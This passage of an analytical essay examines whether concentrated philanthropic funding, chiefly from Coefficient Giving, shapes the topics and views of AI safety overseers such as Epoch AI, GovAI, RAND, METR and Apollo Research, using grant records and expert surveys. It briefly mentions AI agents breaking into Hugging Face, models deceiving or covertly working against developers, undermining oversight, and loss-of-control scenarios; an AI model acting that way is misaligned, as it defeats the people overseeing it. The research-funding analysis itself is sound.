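Calls for proposals influence what groups study. The governance call listed six subject areas, including company policy, law and international governance, and excluded work without major relevance to global catastrophic risks. But it did not prescribe conclusions, and applicants could propose to argue that a current policy idea was unworkable or unwise.

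Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track* is more specific, seeking tests of whether AI agents can automate AI research, master unfamiliar adversarial environments, undermine human oversight or carry out cyberattacks. Applicants may propose other capabilities if they supply a threat model showing how these could lead to catastrophe. An earlier call funded benchmarks that the British and American governments' AI safety institutes used to test Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. A funder's choice of subject can therefore influence overseers it has never funded.

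After a call for proposals, groups that applied will probably shift topics within months, including some rejected applicants that carry on with the projects they designed. Groups that never wanted the grant will probably change less, unless they adopt the new tests. No group needs to change its conclusions, but methods may spread with the tests, along with any errors in those methods.

Overseers also influence the funder. Coefficient Giving took several of its open research questions from a list by the British institute, so when a funding call matches an overseer's agenda, the overseer may have written the agenda first.

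### Guessing, fear and shared advice

Anticipatory conformity occurs when a grantee adjusts its work to what it expects the funder to like, without being asked. Open Philanthropy's *Managing funder grantee dynamics responsibly* describes how staff would suggest an activity and a grantee would occasionally return with a major proposal to do it, even when the grantee had good reasons to think it a bad idea. Potential grantees could also mistake casual interest for encouragement to do a lot of planning. Open Philanthropy told staff to make clear when they were only sharing a passing thought, and to defer to the grantee's judgement.

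Here the same group changes its views, soon after a meeting with the funder or a public hint from it, and often before any money arrives. Groups that hope for a grant but never get one should change too. If the funder later changes its mind, conforming groups should follow, whereas under pure selection groups would keep their views and lose their grants.

Fear of losing renewal mostly leads people to keep quiet. Open Philanthropy wrote that it gets little pushback by default and that potential grantees often fear criticism could cost them funding. According to Coefficient Giving's governance call, a first grant typically provides $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, after which the funder considers renewal, possibly at a larger scale. A grantee therefore risks losing both its current income and its chance to grow.

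Fear of losing a grant can keep a group quiet even if the fear is mistaken. Suppose a group believes that publishing a report would cut its chance of a $2 million renewal from 90% to 60%. It then expects publication to cost it $600,000. Unlike the renewal example above, this requires only that the grantee believe the funder treats the two views differently. Reticence should grow as the funder's decision approaches, ease once the new grant arrives, and be strongest in groups without reserves or other donors.

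Open Philanthropy's admissions concern grantees' plans and their criticism of the funder. They don't show that any evaluator altered a finding about an AI model. A group might flatter its funder about strategy and still report its test results honestly.

Groups whose donors look separate can still depend on the same advisers. The governance call says that outside advisers may review applications, and that more than 20 other philanthropists are interested in the grants the funder recommends. If an adviser dislikes a method, several donors may turn down the same applicant. In its essay on hits-based giving, Open Philanthropy said that its grant officers are sometimes friends with many of the people best suited to be advisers and grantees.

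If shared reviewers produce agreement, groups should become more alike after they start to share a reviewer, whether or not they share a donor. Two grantees of one foundation might diverge if different people review them. A good reviewer may also catch mistakes, making each group more accurate as well as more like the others.

### Explanations that don't need the money

Overseers may agree because they have all seen the same public evidence. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, an overseer could have become more worried regardless of who funded it. If evidence is the cause, opinions should shift soon after it appears, and in the same direction among groups supported by the common funder, by other funders or by none. The timing of a group's grant renewal should make no difference. The funder sees the same evidence, and may start paying for work on a danger just as everyone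 else begins to take it seriously. Its grants would then coincide with the change in opinion without having caused it.

People may also agree because they learned the same methods and worries from the same teachers or while working at the same developer. If so, they should have held their views before the grant and should keep them after losing it or changing employer. Former colleagues with different funders should still have similar views, while people from different backgrounds may continue to disagree under one funder.

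Industry scientists have used shared training to defend themselves. Holman and Bruner quote a 2016 paper by Brain, Stavely and Ortego, who argue that scientists in industry, government and universities come from the same schools and laboratories, so it is irrational to suspect them because of their employer. The argument may show that individuals don't distort their results for money. It doesn't show that their errors are independent, since they could all have learned the same mistakes, and it doesn't address selection, which can happen even if every individual is honest.

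People who are already worried about a danger may also found groups and then look for donors who share that worry. The founder's writings on the danger should then predate both the organisation and its grants, as they would if donors selected groups for their views. The two explanations differ in what would have happened without the funder. If founders mainly sort themselves among donors, a group that lost this funder would have found another and kept the same views. Under selection, the group might have closed, or a rival with different views might have survived. Both can happen at once, since applicants and donors choose each other.

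Grantees may also persuade the funder. Open Philanthropy has called its grantees its most valuable source of input. If several of them convince it that a danger is serious and it then funds more work on that danger, its funding will match the grantees' views because they held those views first.

### Why a link between funding and views is not enough

Funding can change a group's views, or at least the views it publishes, through conformity and fear of losing renewal. A call for proposals can change the group's subject, but it changes the group's views only if studying a danger changes how worried people are about it. Views can also affect funding, when founders seek like-minded donors or grantees persuade their funder. Public evidence and shared training can each influence both funding and views. Under selection, funding and views both affect which groups survive, and observers see only the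 survivors.

All of these structures can produce the same figures. Suppose you survey 100 groups. Of the 50 with a certain donor's money, 40 hold view A. Of the 50 without it, 15 do. Any of these histories would fit:

- Before the grants, 15 groups in each half held A. Another 25 grantees adopted it to please the donor.
- The donor originally funded 80 groups, 40 of which held A. Thirty of the other 40 lost their grants and closed.
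- The founders of 55 groups held A from the start, and 40 of them sought out the donor because it shared their worry.
- The 55 founders learned A at the same university, where 40 of them also met the donor's staff.
- One incident persuaded 55 groups and the donor, which then paid 40 of them to work on the problem.

The donor changed what 25 groups said in the conformity history, and which groups exist in the selection history. In the other three, removing the donor might have changed nobody's view. A survey taken on one date, even a much larger one, can't distinguish the five histories. Research on grants in other fields can show that money sometimes changes judgements, but not which of these histories applies to AI overseers.

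If shared training caused the agreement, five groups could still make the same mistake, and giving each a separate donor wouldn't help.

### Whether grants bind less than other support

Grants plausibly constrain overseers less than developers' support does. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied 12 African AI evaluation projects. They distinguish authority over an evaluation's design from authority over the resources it runs on, such as money, computing power and access to models. They count resources as held by the evaluator if it controls them for the funded period and the provider can't withdraw them at will. They therefore classify philanthropic grants as held by the evaluator and providers' credits as only partly held.

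Two cases from Adan and colleagues show the difference. Sunbird AI in Uganda studied speech recognition, using computing time that a Hewlett Foundation grant paid for. The foundation had no say in the design, and Adan and colleagues rate Sunbird's independence as high, limited by cost. Lelapa AI in South Africa also designed its own work and published it independently, but it used free computing credits that Microsoft could withdraw, and they rate its independence as partial. The comparison is suggestive at most, because the sample is small and their definition of independence partly includes control over resources. Sunbird was also testing speech models it had trained itself, so its funder had little reason to object to the results.

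Developers have powers that foundations lack. A foundation can refuse an evaluator's next grant, but it can't cut off access to a developer's model halfway through a test. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out that developers control the terms whether they invite outside evaluators or pay them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites research which found that companies implicitly threaten to ban independent researchers who demonstrate safety flaws, and that their terms of service often prohibit such research. Where developers pay for the assessment, Brundage and colleagues see a significant risk that assessors competing for contracts will start to rubber-stamp.

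The need for renewal weakens the case for grants but does not overturn it. Suppose an evaluator has a two-year grant, no reserves and no other donor. Three months in, it has money for another 21 months whatever it publishes, but 18 months later it has money for only three. Adan and colleagues code both moments the same way because they cover only the funded period. They recognise this limit. In their notes on Sunbird, they write that continuing depends on renewal of the grant, and they argue more generally that project funding suits single evaluations better than the standing capacity needed to monitor AI systems over time.

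Adan and colleagues assess whether evaluators can choose their targets and publish without approval. Anticipatory conformity is harder to detect this way, because an evaluator that is completely free to publish may still choose its next project with the funder in mind, and it would get the same high rating as one that ignores the funder.

A developer and a funder may also push an evaluator in different directions. A developer usually benefits from a reassuring report, while a funder that gives because it fears catastrophe may be more receptive to an alarming one, unless it also owns part of the developer. An evaluator that needs access from the developer and grants from the funder could therefore understate one danger and overstate another, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

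Grants probably constrain evaluators less from day to day than developers' support does. Near renewal, a grant's influence depends largely on how much of the evaluator's income it supplies and how quickly another donor with different advisers could replace it.

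## What grant records show

A few overseers publish enough detail for readers to work out what share of their income comes from a given funder. Most name their donors but not the amounts, and one identifies an important backer only as "a major individual donor".

### The money in the whole field

There is no official total for AI safety philanthropy. An informal tally from mid-2026, put together from grant lists, announcements and some guesswork, gives these amounts in millions of dollars:

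| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | 35 | 30 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Four smaller funders together | about 20 | about 20 |

On these figures, Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the listed money in 2025 and would supply about 56% in 2026. Its share falls even though its spending more than doubles, because Longview's giving grows almost sixfold and the OpenAI Foundation starts making grants. The foundation is a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, so an evaluator that avoids money connected with developers might well refuse its grants. Without the foundation, Coefficient's share for 2026 is about 65%.

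A standard way to measure this sort of concentration in economics is to square each funder's share, add up the squares and divide one by the total, so that ten equal funders count as ten. The tally lists eleven funders, but the 2025 amounts are equivalent to about 1.8 equal funders and the 2026 estimates to about 2.7.

None of the figures is precise. The $400 million covers only grants that Coefficient has made public, in two of its funds. It is also more than the unaudited count mentioned earlier, which put the total for AI safety research since 2017 at $336 million, so the two counts must define the field very differently. Longview's figure for 2026 is double its total for the first six months. The OpenAI Foundation's is a guess based on $130 million of grants announced so far and a plan to give away $1 billion across all its causes. Some money appears twice, for instance when one small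 fund makes its grants through another. Double counting among the four smaller funders hardly matters, since removing all of them would raise Coefficient's 2025 share by less than three percentage points.

Most of this money doesn't go to overseers, which is a bigger problem here. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) describes how it also funds doctoral scholarships, introductory courses and technical research. Its known awards in 2025 to Epoch AI, the Forecasting Research Institute, GovAI and RAND come to about $35 million, roughly 9% of the $400 million. A funder could dominate the field and still matter little to the overseers, or the reverse, so each organisation's own accounts are needed to tell how much it relies on that funder.

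### Three overseers with large grants from Coefficient

Epoch AI's *Funders* is the most useful disclosure, because it lists nearly every donation of $70,000 or more with its date and amount. Nine grants from Coefficient between June 2022 and October 2026 total $47.8 million, about 96% of the money from donations with stated amounts. The latest grant, of $22.7 million, is nearly half of Coefficient's total, but Coefficient's share would still be about 93% if all donations from October 2026 were excluded. The other donors gave $2.2 million, more than half of it from SFF or directly from SFF's main donor, Jaan Tallinn.

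The 96% leaves out Epoch's contracts. Epoch has worked for clients including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, the British government and the EU's AI Office, and doesn't disclose how much any of them paid. It does say that most of its funding comes from grants and donations. If that has been true throughout, and small gifts are a minor part of the total, Coefficient has supplied between about 48% and 96% of Epoch's income, and the share could be near either end of that range.

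In 2025 Epoch received $8.6 million from Coefficient, which was 86% of the itemised donations to Epoch that year but equal to only about 2% of what Coefficient gave to AI safety. If Coefficient stopped funding Epoch, Epoch would have to replace most of its donated income, while Coefficient's budget would barely change.

The Forecasting Research Institute's grants from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) are public, but its total funding is not, so the funder's share cannot be calculated. Open Philanthropy recommended $6.3 million over three years for research on forecasting methods. Its *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* adds $10.1 million over three years from February 2025. Two smaller grants provided $1.1 million for a panel of experts to forecast AI capabilities, adoption and economic effects, and $100,000 for a benchmark that tests how well language models forecast. The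 four grants total $17.6 million. The institute's *Advancing the science of forecasting* credits Coefficient and other philanthropic sources but does not give their shares.

Coefficient therefore paid for the expert panel as well as the institute's general running costs. The panel's forecasts and Epoch's trend data have the same main known funder. But the panel's experts don't depend on that grant for their income, so the money can influence which questions the institute asks more directly than the answers it gets.

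GovAI's case is similar. Open Philanthropy lists ten grants to it between 2020 and February 2025, worth $13.0 million, and Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* records another $2.8 million. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists Coefficient, SFF and Longview as its funders that year, along with many donors on two giving platforms, but doesn't include the amount each gave. The report puts total spending for 2025 at $11.9 million, almost twice the 2024 figure. Coefficient's 2025 awards with known amounts total $6.2 million, equal to 52% of that spending.

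This 52% only approximates a share of income, because a grant awarded in June may pay for work in the following year, and part of the 2025 spending may have come from earlier grants. Good Ventures also refers to a grant in May 2025 that the $6.2 million doesn't include. Coefficient probably pays for about half of GovAI's work, though the true share could be higher or lower.

### Overseers with other main backers

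METR lists a much wider set of donors, and Coefficient is not among them. Besides those already mentioned, METR names Schmidt Sciences, the Astralis and Sijbrandij foundations, staff of the trading firm Jane Street, and the pooled funds of Effektiv Spenden, a German donation adviser. A small part of its income comes from a contract to help the European AI Office assess the risk of losing control of AI systems.

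METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project*, from October 2024, contains the only large amount attached to any name on the list. The Audacious Project raised about $38 million for Canary, a joint effort by METR and RAND to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities, including about $17 million for METR. Without METR's total income, outsiders cannot tell whether the $17 million made the Audacious Project its dominant funder for a while or one of several large ones.

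The AI Futures Project is a small nonprofit best known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how very capable AI might arrive. It says its money comes mainly from SFF and the unnamed "major individual donor". Manifund's *AI Futures Project* (2025) lists a $1.44 million grant from SFF in September 2025 and $3.05 million from private donors. SFF also promised to match the next $500,000 in donations. SFF supplied about a third of the money in that announcement, and anonymous donors supplied the rest. Outsiders can't tell whether any of these donors also fund other overseers, and this is the largest gap in the disclosures of any forecasting group considered here.

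Apollo Research has changed its funding model. Open Philanthropy gave it $1.5 million in start-up money in June 2023 and $2.2 million for general support in May 2024, when Apollo relied mainly on philanthropy. In January 2026 Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company that may make profits but has a stated social purpose. It named ten investors in the new company (Apollo Research, 2026), including Macroscopic Ventures, which is also one of the larger AI safety donors. Philanthropy will continue to support Apollo's governance work and some of its research.

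Apollo's grant history therefore doesn't reliably show who can put pressure on it today. Investors now own part of Apollo, and it plans to sell tools for monitoring AI agents, starting with companies that lead in building or using them. Some of those customers may be the developers whose models it evaluates. An analyst who tracked only grants would see Apollo depending less on Coefficient but would miss the investors and customers it may now depend on instead.

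Coefficient Giving cites Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that work against their users, as one of its successful grantees but doesn't give a grant amount. FAR.AI, another nonprofit that tests AI systems and studies their safety, had over $30 million in funding commitments in 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists five principal supporters, starting with Coefficient, but doesn't break down the total by funder.

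### RAND and the choice of denominator

Grantable's *The Rand Corporation* summarises American tax filings and finds $50.0 million of grants to RAND between 2020 and 2024. Good Ventures gave $39.3 million of this, or 79%, all of it in 2023 and 2024. That percentage can badly mislead readers by suggesting that Good Ventures has captured RAND.

But the filings cover only grants from organisations that have to report them, and RAND gets most of its revenue from government contracts. Its revenue in the 2025 financial year was $469.7 million, according to RAND's *How We're Funded*. Spread over two years, Good Ventures' $39.3 million is about $20 million a year, or roughly 4% of that revenue. Contributions and foundation money of every kind came to $91.4 million in 2025. Even if Coefficient had directed all of that money, its share of revenue would have been below 20%, and the actual share was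 clearly lower because RAND lists dozens of other donors.

The important question is how much of RAND's AI work depends on this donor, which neither the 79% nor the 4% figure measures. The gifts were concentrated on technology policy. In April 2023, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million for its president, Jason Matheny, to spend at his discretion, and he used it to start a training programme and a research fund. Open Philanthropy gave a further $2.5 million to the same two projects. In August 2024, it gave $6 million to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, and Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* (2026) lists $10 million more in September 2025.

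But not all of the money went to AI. Matheny gave part of the $10.5 million gift recorded in Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* to RAND's graduate school and part to a new centre for the study of China. RAND doesn't publish a budget for its AI work. At a hypothetical cost of $40 million a year, Coefficient's share would be 25% if half of the $20 million went to that work and 50% if all of it did.

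A large parent institution still gives some protection that a funder's share of one department's funding doesn't capture. If Coefficient withdrew, RAND could in principle move staff to other projects or cover a gap from its own funds, and it would survive either way. A nonprofit with twenty employees and one big donor doesn't have those options. But this mainly protects RAND as an institution, and researchers whose programme exists because of the gifts may feel as exposed as anyone at Epoch.

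### Overseers and funders compared

The table sets these disclosures side by side. "Not stated" means that the sources in that row give no figure.

| Overseer | Money from Coefficient or Good Ventures | Share | Other named backers | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | $47.8m | 96% of itemised donations; share of all income not stated | SFF, Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, Sentinel Bio | June 2022 to Oct 2026 | Epoch AI |
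| Forecasting Research Institute | $17.6m | Not stated | Not stated | Grants up to Feb 2025 | Open Philanthropy |
| GovAI | $15.8m | Not stated; known 2025 awards equal 52% of 2025 spending | SFF, Longview | 2020 to June 2025 | Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, GovAI |
| RAND | $39.3m | 79% of grants in tax filings; about 4% of revenue; share of AI work not stated | SFF, Tallinn, Longview, Effektiv Spenden | 2023 to 2024; revenue and other backers 2025 | Grantable, RAND, Longterm Wiki |
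| Apollo Research | $3.7m | Not stated | Macroscopic Ventures and other investors | Grants 2023 to 2024; investors Jan 2026 | Open Philanthropy, Apollo Research |
| Redwood Research | Named as grantee, amount not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Oct 2025 | Coefficient Giving |
| FAR.AI | Named as supporter, amount not stated | Not stated | SFF, Schmidt Sciences, CSET, AI Safety Fund | 2025 | *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* |
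| METR | None listed | Not stated | Audacious Project ($17m), SFF, Longview, Schmidt Sciences, British AI Security Institute | Oct 2024 and 2026 | METR, METR |
| AI Futures Project | None listed | Not stated | SFF ($1.44m), unnamed donors ($3.05m) | Sept 2025 | Manifund |

Seven of the nine overseers have received money from Coefficient or Good Ventures, six from SFF or Tallinn, and all nine from at least one of these two groups of donors. The overlap extends beyond Coefficient. SFF gives far less, but it funds almost as many of these overseers, including the two that list nothing from Coefficient.

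The amounts are spread much less evenly than the links. A $195,000 grant from SFF and a $22.7 million grant from Coefficient each count as one link to Epoch, though they are unlikely to matter equally. These nine organisations are well known and work in one part of the field, so the pattern may not hold for university laboratories or groups that study AI's present harms.

### Money that arrives through someone else

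Counting only direct grants can understate the overlap in overseers' funding, because some money reaches them through intermediary organisations, in what are called pass-through grants. The intermediary may simply forward the money or may decide for itself who gets it, and this difference is easy to miss in a list of names.

Donor-advised funds are almost conduits. A donor gives money to a charity, which holds it in an account and makes grants on the donor's recommendation, but the charity is the legal giver. One of RAND's listed donors is "National Philanthropic Trust (as recommended by Coefficient Giving)". Without the words in brackets, a reader of the list would not connect that gift with Coefficient. RAND also lists the same trust with no adviser named, as well as Fidelity Charitable and Vanguard Charitable, which manage accounts of the same kind. The list doesn't identify who recommended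 those gifts.

Fiscal sponsors can similarly obscure who ultimately receives a donation. Before Apollo became a company, donations to it went to Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit that held the money and assigned it to Apollo. A search of donors' tax filings for "Apollo Research" could therefore miss gifts made out to its sponsor.

Regranting organisations choose their own grantees. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is one of FAR.AI's five principal supporters, and Coefficient Giving says that it has supported CSET. Some of CSET's money for FAR.AI may or may not have come from Coefficient. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, backs another of the five, the AI Safety Fund. FAR.AI presents its funding as diverse, and its list of supporters is, but two of the five are intermediaries, so the diversity of its funding also depends on who backs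 them.

Pooled funds can increase or reduce the overlap. Lightcone Commons, a new grant programme that expects to give $20 million in 2026, takes its first money from both Tallinn and Moskovitz and uses SFF's selection process. A group with grants from Coefficient, SFF and Lightcone Commons would list three funders, but most of the money would come from two people. The Audacious Project reduced the overlap by bringing METR and RAND money from other donors. Its pool includes the Gates Foundation, the Skoll Foundation and MacKenzie Scott, none of whom is a major AI safety funder in the mid-2026 tally. However, it also gave two overseers a stake in the same project.

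Shared advice is even harder to detect in grant records, because the money does belong to different people. Coefficient's staff suggest a set of grants every quarter or year to individual donors who want this, and introduce donors to the pooled funds of Longview and others. Coefficient describes Longview as independent of it, and donors are free to ignore advice. Still, a donor who asks for help finding good grants presumably follows at least some of the suggestions.

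Some of this advice is meant to diversify a grantee's donors. Coefficient Giving argues that policy groups benefit from funders who fit their setting. A group working on European policy, for example, should have recognisably European donors, and a conservative group should have conservative donors. This makes sense if the aim is to be heard in Brussels or by Republicans, but donors of different nationalities and politics may all have been advised to fund the group by the same team in the same quarter.

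An invented overseer shows how far the measures can diverge. It has five donors, each of whom supplies 20% of its income:

- Coefficient Giving is one of them.
- A private donor gives on Coefficient's recommendation.
- A pooled fund gets 30% of its own money from Good Ventures, on Coefficient's advice.
- The last two donors have no connection with Coefficient.

The website shows 20% of income coming from Coefficient. Adding Good Ventures' part of the pooled fund (0.3 × 20%) raises the share to 26%, and counting all the income that Coefficient's judgement helped to bring in raises it to 46%. Public records usually supply only the first figure, which matters if you're worried about a donor's finances. The last figure matters if you're worried that one team's mistakes about what is worth funding will spread to everybody.

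### From exposure to influence

All these percentages measure exposure, meaning how much income an overseer would lose if a funder left. They don't measure influence, which is the difference the funder makes to what the overseer studies or concludes. An institute that gets 96% of its donations from one source might publish exactly what it would have published with other funding. Another might shelve a report over a funder that provides only 10%, because that money pays for the only person who could finish it.

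A funder's share of a group's income is an incomplete measure of exposure because it leaves out how easily the group could replace the money. Two groups with the same share would get the same entry in the table above, even if only one had a year's reserves and a standing offer from another foundation. Coefficient says that many of its leading grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any single source, which suggests that they also worry about how replaceable their funding is. It adds that these targets can work like a matching offer, since each dollar from elsewhere allows a grantee to accept about one more from Good Ventures. New donors then increase the group's income but leave Good Ventures' share at around half.

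Grant lists also leave out the groups a funder turned down and the projects that groups never proposed because they expected a refusal. These would be the best evidence of selection by the funder, or of groups conforming in advance to what they expect it to want.

Concentrated funding can do harm even when it doesn't influence anyone's judgement. Coefficient has acknowledged that it was slow to act on the view that more capable AI was making technical safety research more valuable, and that it later had to catch up. When a funder with 70% of the money is late, much of the field is late too, however independently each grantee thinks. Coefficient was glad that AISTOF, a small multi-donor fund, had been supporting some of this research in the meantime. Relying heavily on one donor also exposes grantees to that donor's conflicts of interest, such as Good Ventures' link to Anthropic shares.

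Grant records help identify which organizations to compare. Epoch AI and the Forecasting Research Institute both publish work on how fast AI is progressing, and both have large grants from Coefficient. The AI Futures Project also forecasts AI progress, but its money comes from SFF and donors it doesn't name. If Epoch AI and the Forecasting Research Institute agreed with each other and differed from the AI Futures Project, funding would be a possible but weak explanation, because the AI Futures Project also chose its staff, methods and donors differently, and one of its unnamed donors might be taking Coefficient's advice.

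## What the groups publish, compared

Readers can check two of the three claims about common funders, those about shared focus and shared error, against the overseers' published work. That work offers plenty of evidence on focus but much less on error, because few of the overseers' judgements can yet be compared with a known answer.

### The dangers each group studies

METR thinks humanity could lose control of AI systems that are broadly more capable than people and pursue goals that conflict with human goals. This could happen without anyone wanting it, because decision-makers might not see the danger coming, or some might see it and fail to coordinate with the rest. METR also warns that superficial attempts to align a model can produce flattery or deception instead of good behaviour.

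RAND's tests of AI systems mostly examine how people could use those systems to do harm. The Audacious Project funded both this work and METR's through Canary, with the work deliberately divided by threat model. When METR announced the funding, it said it would develop tests of whether models can act as autonomous agents, while RAND's parallel work concentrated on misuse.

The AI Now Institute, a New York policy group with other philanthropic backers, has different concerns. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), the institute's Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West and its co-founder Meredith Whittaker argued that the preoccupation with AI-assisted chemical, biological and nuclear weapons had crowded out discussion of how armed forces already use AI models for surveillance and targeting. Their objection is about which risks get attention, so better tests for bioweapons wouldn't answer it.

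| Group | Main danger | Who or what causes it | Known backers |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Developers lose control of AI agents | The AI system | Audacious Project, SFF and others |
| Apollo Research | Models work covertly against their developers | The AI system | Coefficient at first, now mainly investors |
| AI Futures Project | A race to build AI ends in loss of control, or in a few people holding the power | The AI system, or whoever controls it | SFF, unnamed donors |
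| RAND's AI testing | People use AI to cause mass harm | A human attacker | Audacious Project, Coefficient |
| AI Now Institute | Corporate power and military use | Companies and governments | Other foundations |

Coefficient's funding of these groups isn't concentrated on one threat model. Two of the three groups most concerned with AI systems escaping control list no Coefficient funding, while RAND, which has received a lot, mostly tests for misuse. SFF's funding is slightly more concentrated, since it supports both METR and the AI Futures Project, but it also supports RAND.

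The groups differ less when the dangers are described more broadly. The first four in the table all worry about catastrophes and look for the cause in the most advanced models. None of their tests would reveal a benefits office using an ordinary model to turn down people who qualify. So the claim that the groups share a focus is fairly weak for loss of control but much stronger for catastrophe in general.

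### Who put catastrophe at the centre

Uma Kalkar and colleagues make the stronger version of the claim about independent verification organisations, the licensed bodies that several American states and members of Congress want to use to check AI systems. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* criticises the plans for these bodies for concentrating on frontier models and catastrophic risk and neglecting harms that are already common.

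Their own list of eight American laws and bills supports this only in part. Three of the eight, an Illinois law and two federal proposals, specify catastrophic risk. But those three also go furthest, because they provide for regular audits of frontier developers. The other five set up voluntary licences, a register, a pilot scheme or a study.

Kalkar and colleagues hold the developers responsible for the framing. They point to a draft bill that Anthropic offered to Congress, under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a biological weapon, cyberattack or loss of control that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. They also cite Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva, who found that evaluators and developers' staff move in the same social circles and think about AI risk in similar ways, and who feared an ideological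 "monoculture". Foundations play no part in this account, so if it is right, replacing the funders would change the framing little.

Kalkar and her co-authors also have a stake in this, because they work for organisations such as Humane Intelligence and the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, which would presumably have more to do if verification covered AI in everyday use.

Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, give money a bigger role. They describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group of people with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge, whose community-building and research reinforce each other. They trace this through four activities: web forums and careers advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. A student might join a reading group, take careers advice from the same network, get a job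 at an AI company and read the network's papers. Such a person would probably share much of the funder's outlook before applying for a grant.

This is a plausible route to shared errors, but Ahmed and colleagues set out to describe one community in depth and mostly left out parallel ones, such as AI ethics, so it's hard to know how unusual the pattern is. Economists and climate scientists also share teachers, conferences and funders. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes a related complaint, that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities and may have lost some of academia's strengths as well as its problems.

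Ahmed and colleagues also describe something close to a natural experiment. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, which gave away money committed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, made many grants to this community. The fund dissolved within the year, after FTX went bankrupt, but the researchers found the community still thriving. Its ideas didn't depend on that one donor, though they may have depended on having some sympathetic donor, since Open Philanthropy and others kept giving.

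FTX collapsed in November 2022, the same month that OpenAI released ChatGPT. *From Paperclips to Bombs*, which used a text classifier to track how an online AI safety community wrote about risk, found a significant shift towards more tangible dangers after ChatGPT, and a smaller one after GPT-4. Most authors wrote about the whole range of risks, so the shift didn't come from the community splitting into camps. ChatGPT's release is the obvious explanation, and it would have affected people whoever funded them. But the change in funders happened at nearly the same time, so the timing alone can't rule it out as a cause.

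### How unusual the focus is

Surveys of people outside these groups give some idea of what groups with different funders might have published. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI* found that only 3% of the researchers surveyed were most worried about out-of-control AI threatening human existence, and that this worry was not among their ten most common concerns.

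Misuse is a much more common worry. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, a 2026 survey of national security leaders, 72% put misuse by adversaries among the top three threats to American security, ahead of automated disinformation. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The survey had funding from the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which reviewed the design but had no influence on the analysis. When each expert picked the three most worrying of 24 risks, weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%.

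If the experts had each picked three of the 24 risks at random, each risk would have got about 12.5%, and the most popular one got only about twice that. Their choices remained scattered even though they had seen each other's ratings and reasons over three rounds, in a procedure called a Delphi study that helps people converge.

Saeri and colleagues separately asked a bank-funded panel of experts how likely each risk was to turn catastrophic within five years if companies and governments did nothing new. Experts answered only for the risks they knew about. Their estimates were 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, and about 17% for misaligned AI, so the panel did take misalignment seriously. I wouldn't rely on the exact figures, because "catastrophic" covered anything from a million deaths to $100 billion in losses, which are hardly equivalent. Saeri and colleagues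 themselves call the figures summaries of belief.

RAND's focus on misuse therefore doesn't have to be explained by its donors, because security officials and a bank's panel of experts share it. The concern about AI systems escaping control is more distinctive. People who hold it may have got it from funders, or they may know something others don't. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with safety concepts were also the least concerned about catastrophe. That could be because learning the arguments makes people worried, or because only worried people bother to learn them.

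### Disagreement among safety researchers

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) tested whether people in AI safety all imagine the same disaster. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, they wrote to 135 researchers, of whom 75 replied. They asked the researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide 100% between five scenarios and "other". Three scenarios involved powerful misaligned systems taking control of the future, and the other two were war and deliberate misuse.

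The median answers were close, at between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for "other", even though the researchers did not all spread their probability evenly. For each scenario, at least one researcher gave it 70% or more, and 77% of the researchers gave at least one scenario a chance of 5% or less. The average distance between a researcher's answer and the mean was between 9 and 18 percentage points, depending on the scenario. If the researchers had split into six equal camps, each certain of a different answer, that distance would have been about 28 points. The actual disagreement was roughly a third to two thirds of that.

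The survey's scenarios overlapped, and Clarke and his co-authors advised readers to take the results cautiously. The median researcher still gave the three misalignment scenarios a combined 50%, so the field did lean towards them. But 69% had, for whatever reason, lowered their estimate of the best-known scenario, in which a single superintelligent system takes over, since entering the field.

The newest survey, *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* (2026), collected answers in February 2026 and covers 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security who agreed to publish theirs. Their median probability that humanity goes extinct or is permanently disempowered before 2100 was 25%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and half fell between 14% and 50%.

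They agreed more about where effort should go. Forty-three of the 59 wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. On average they leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing misaligned AI from taking over, the danger most closely associated with this community. Those who expected human-level AI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on this, while those who expected it later leaned towards spending less.

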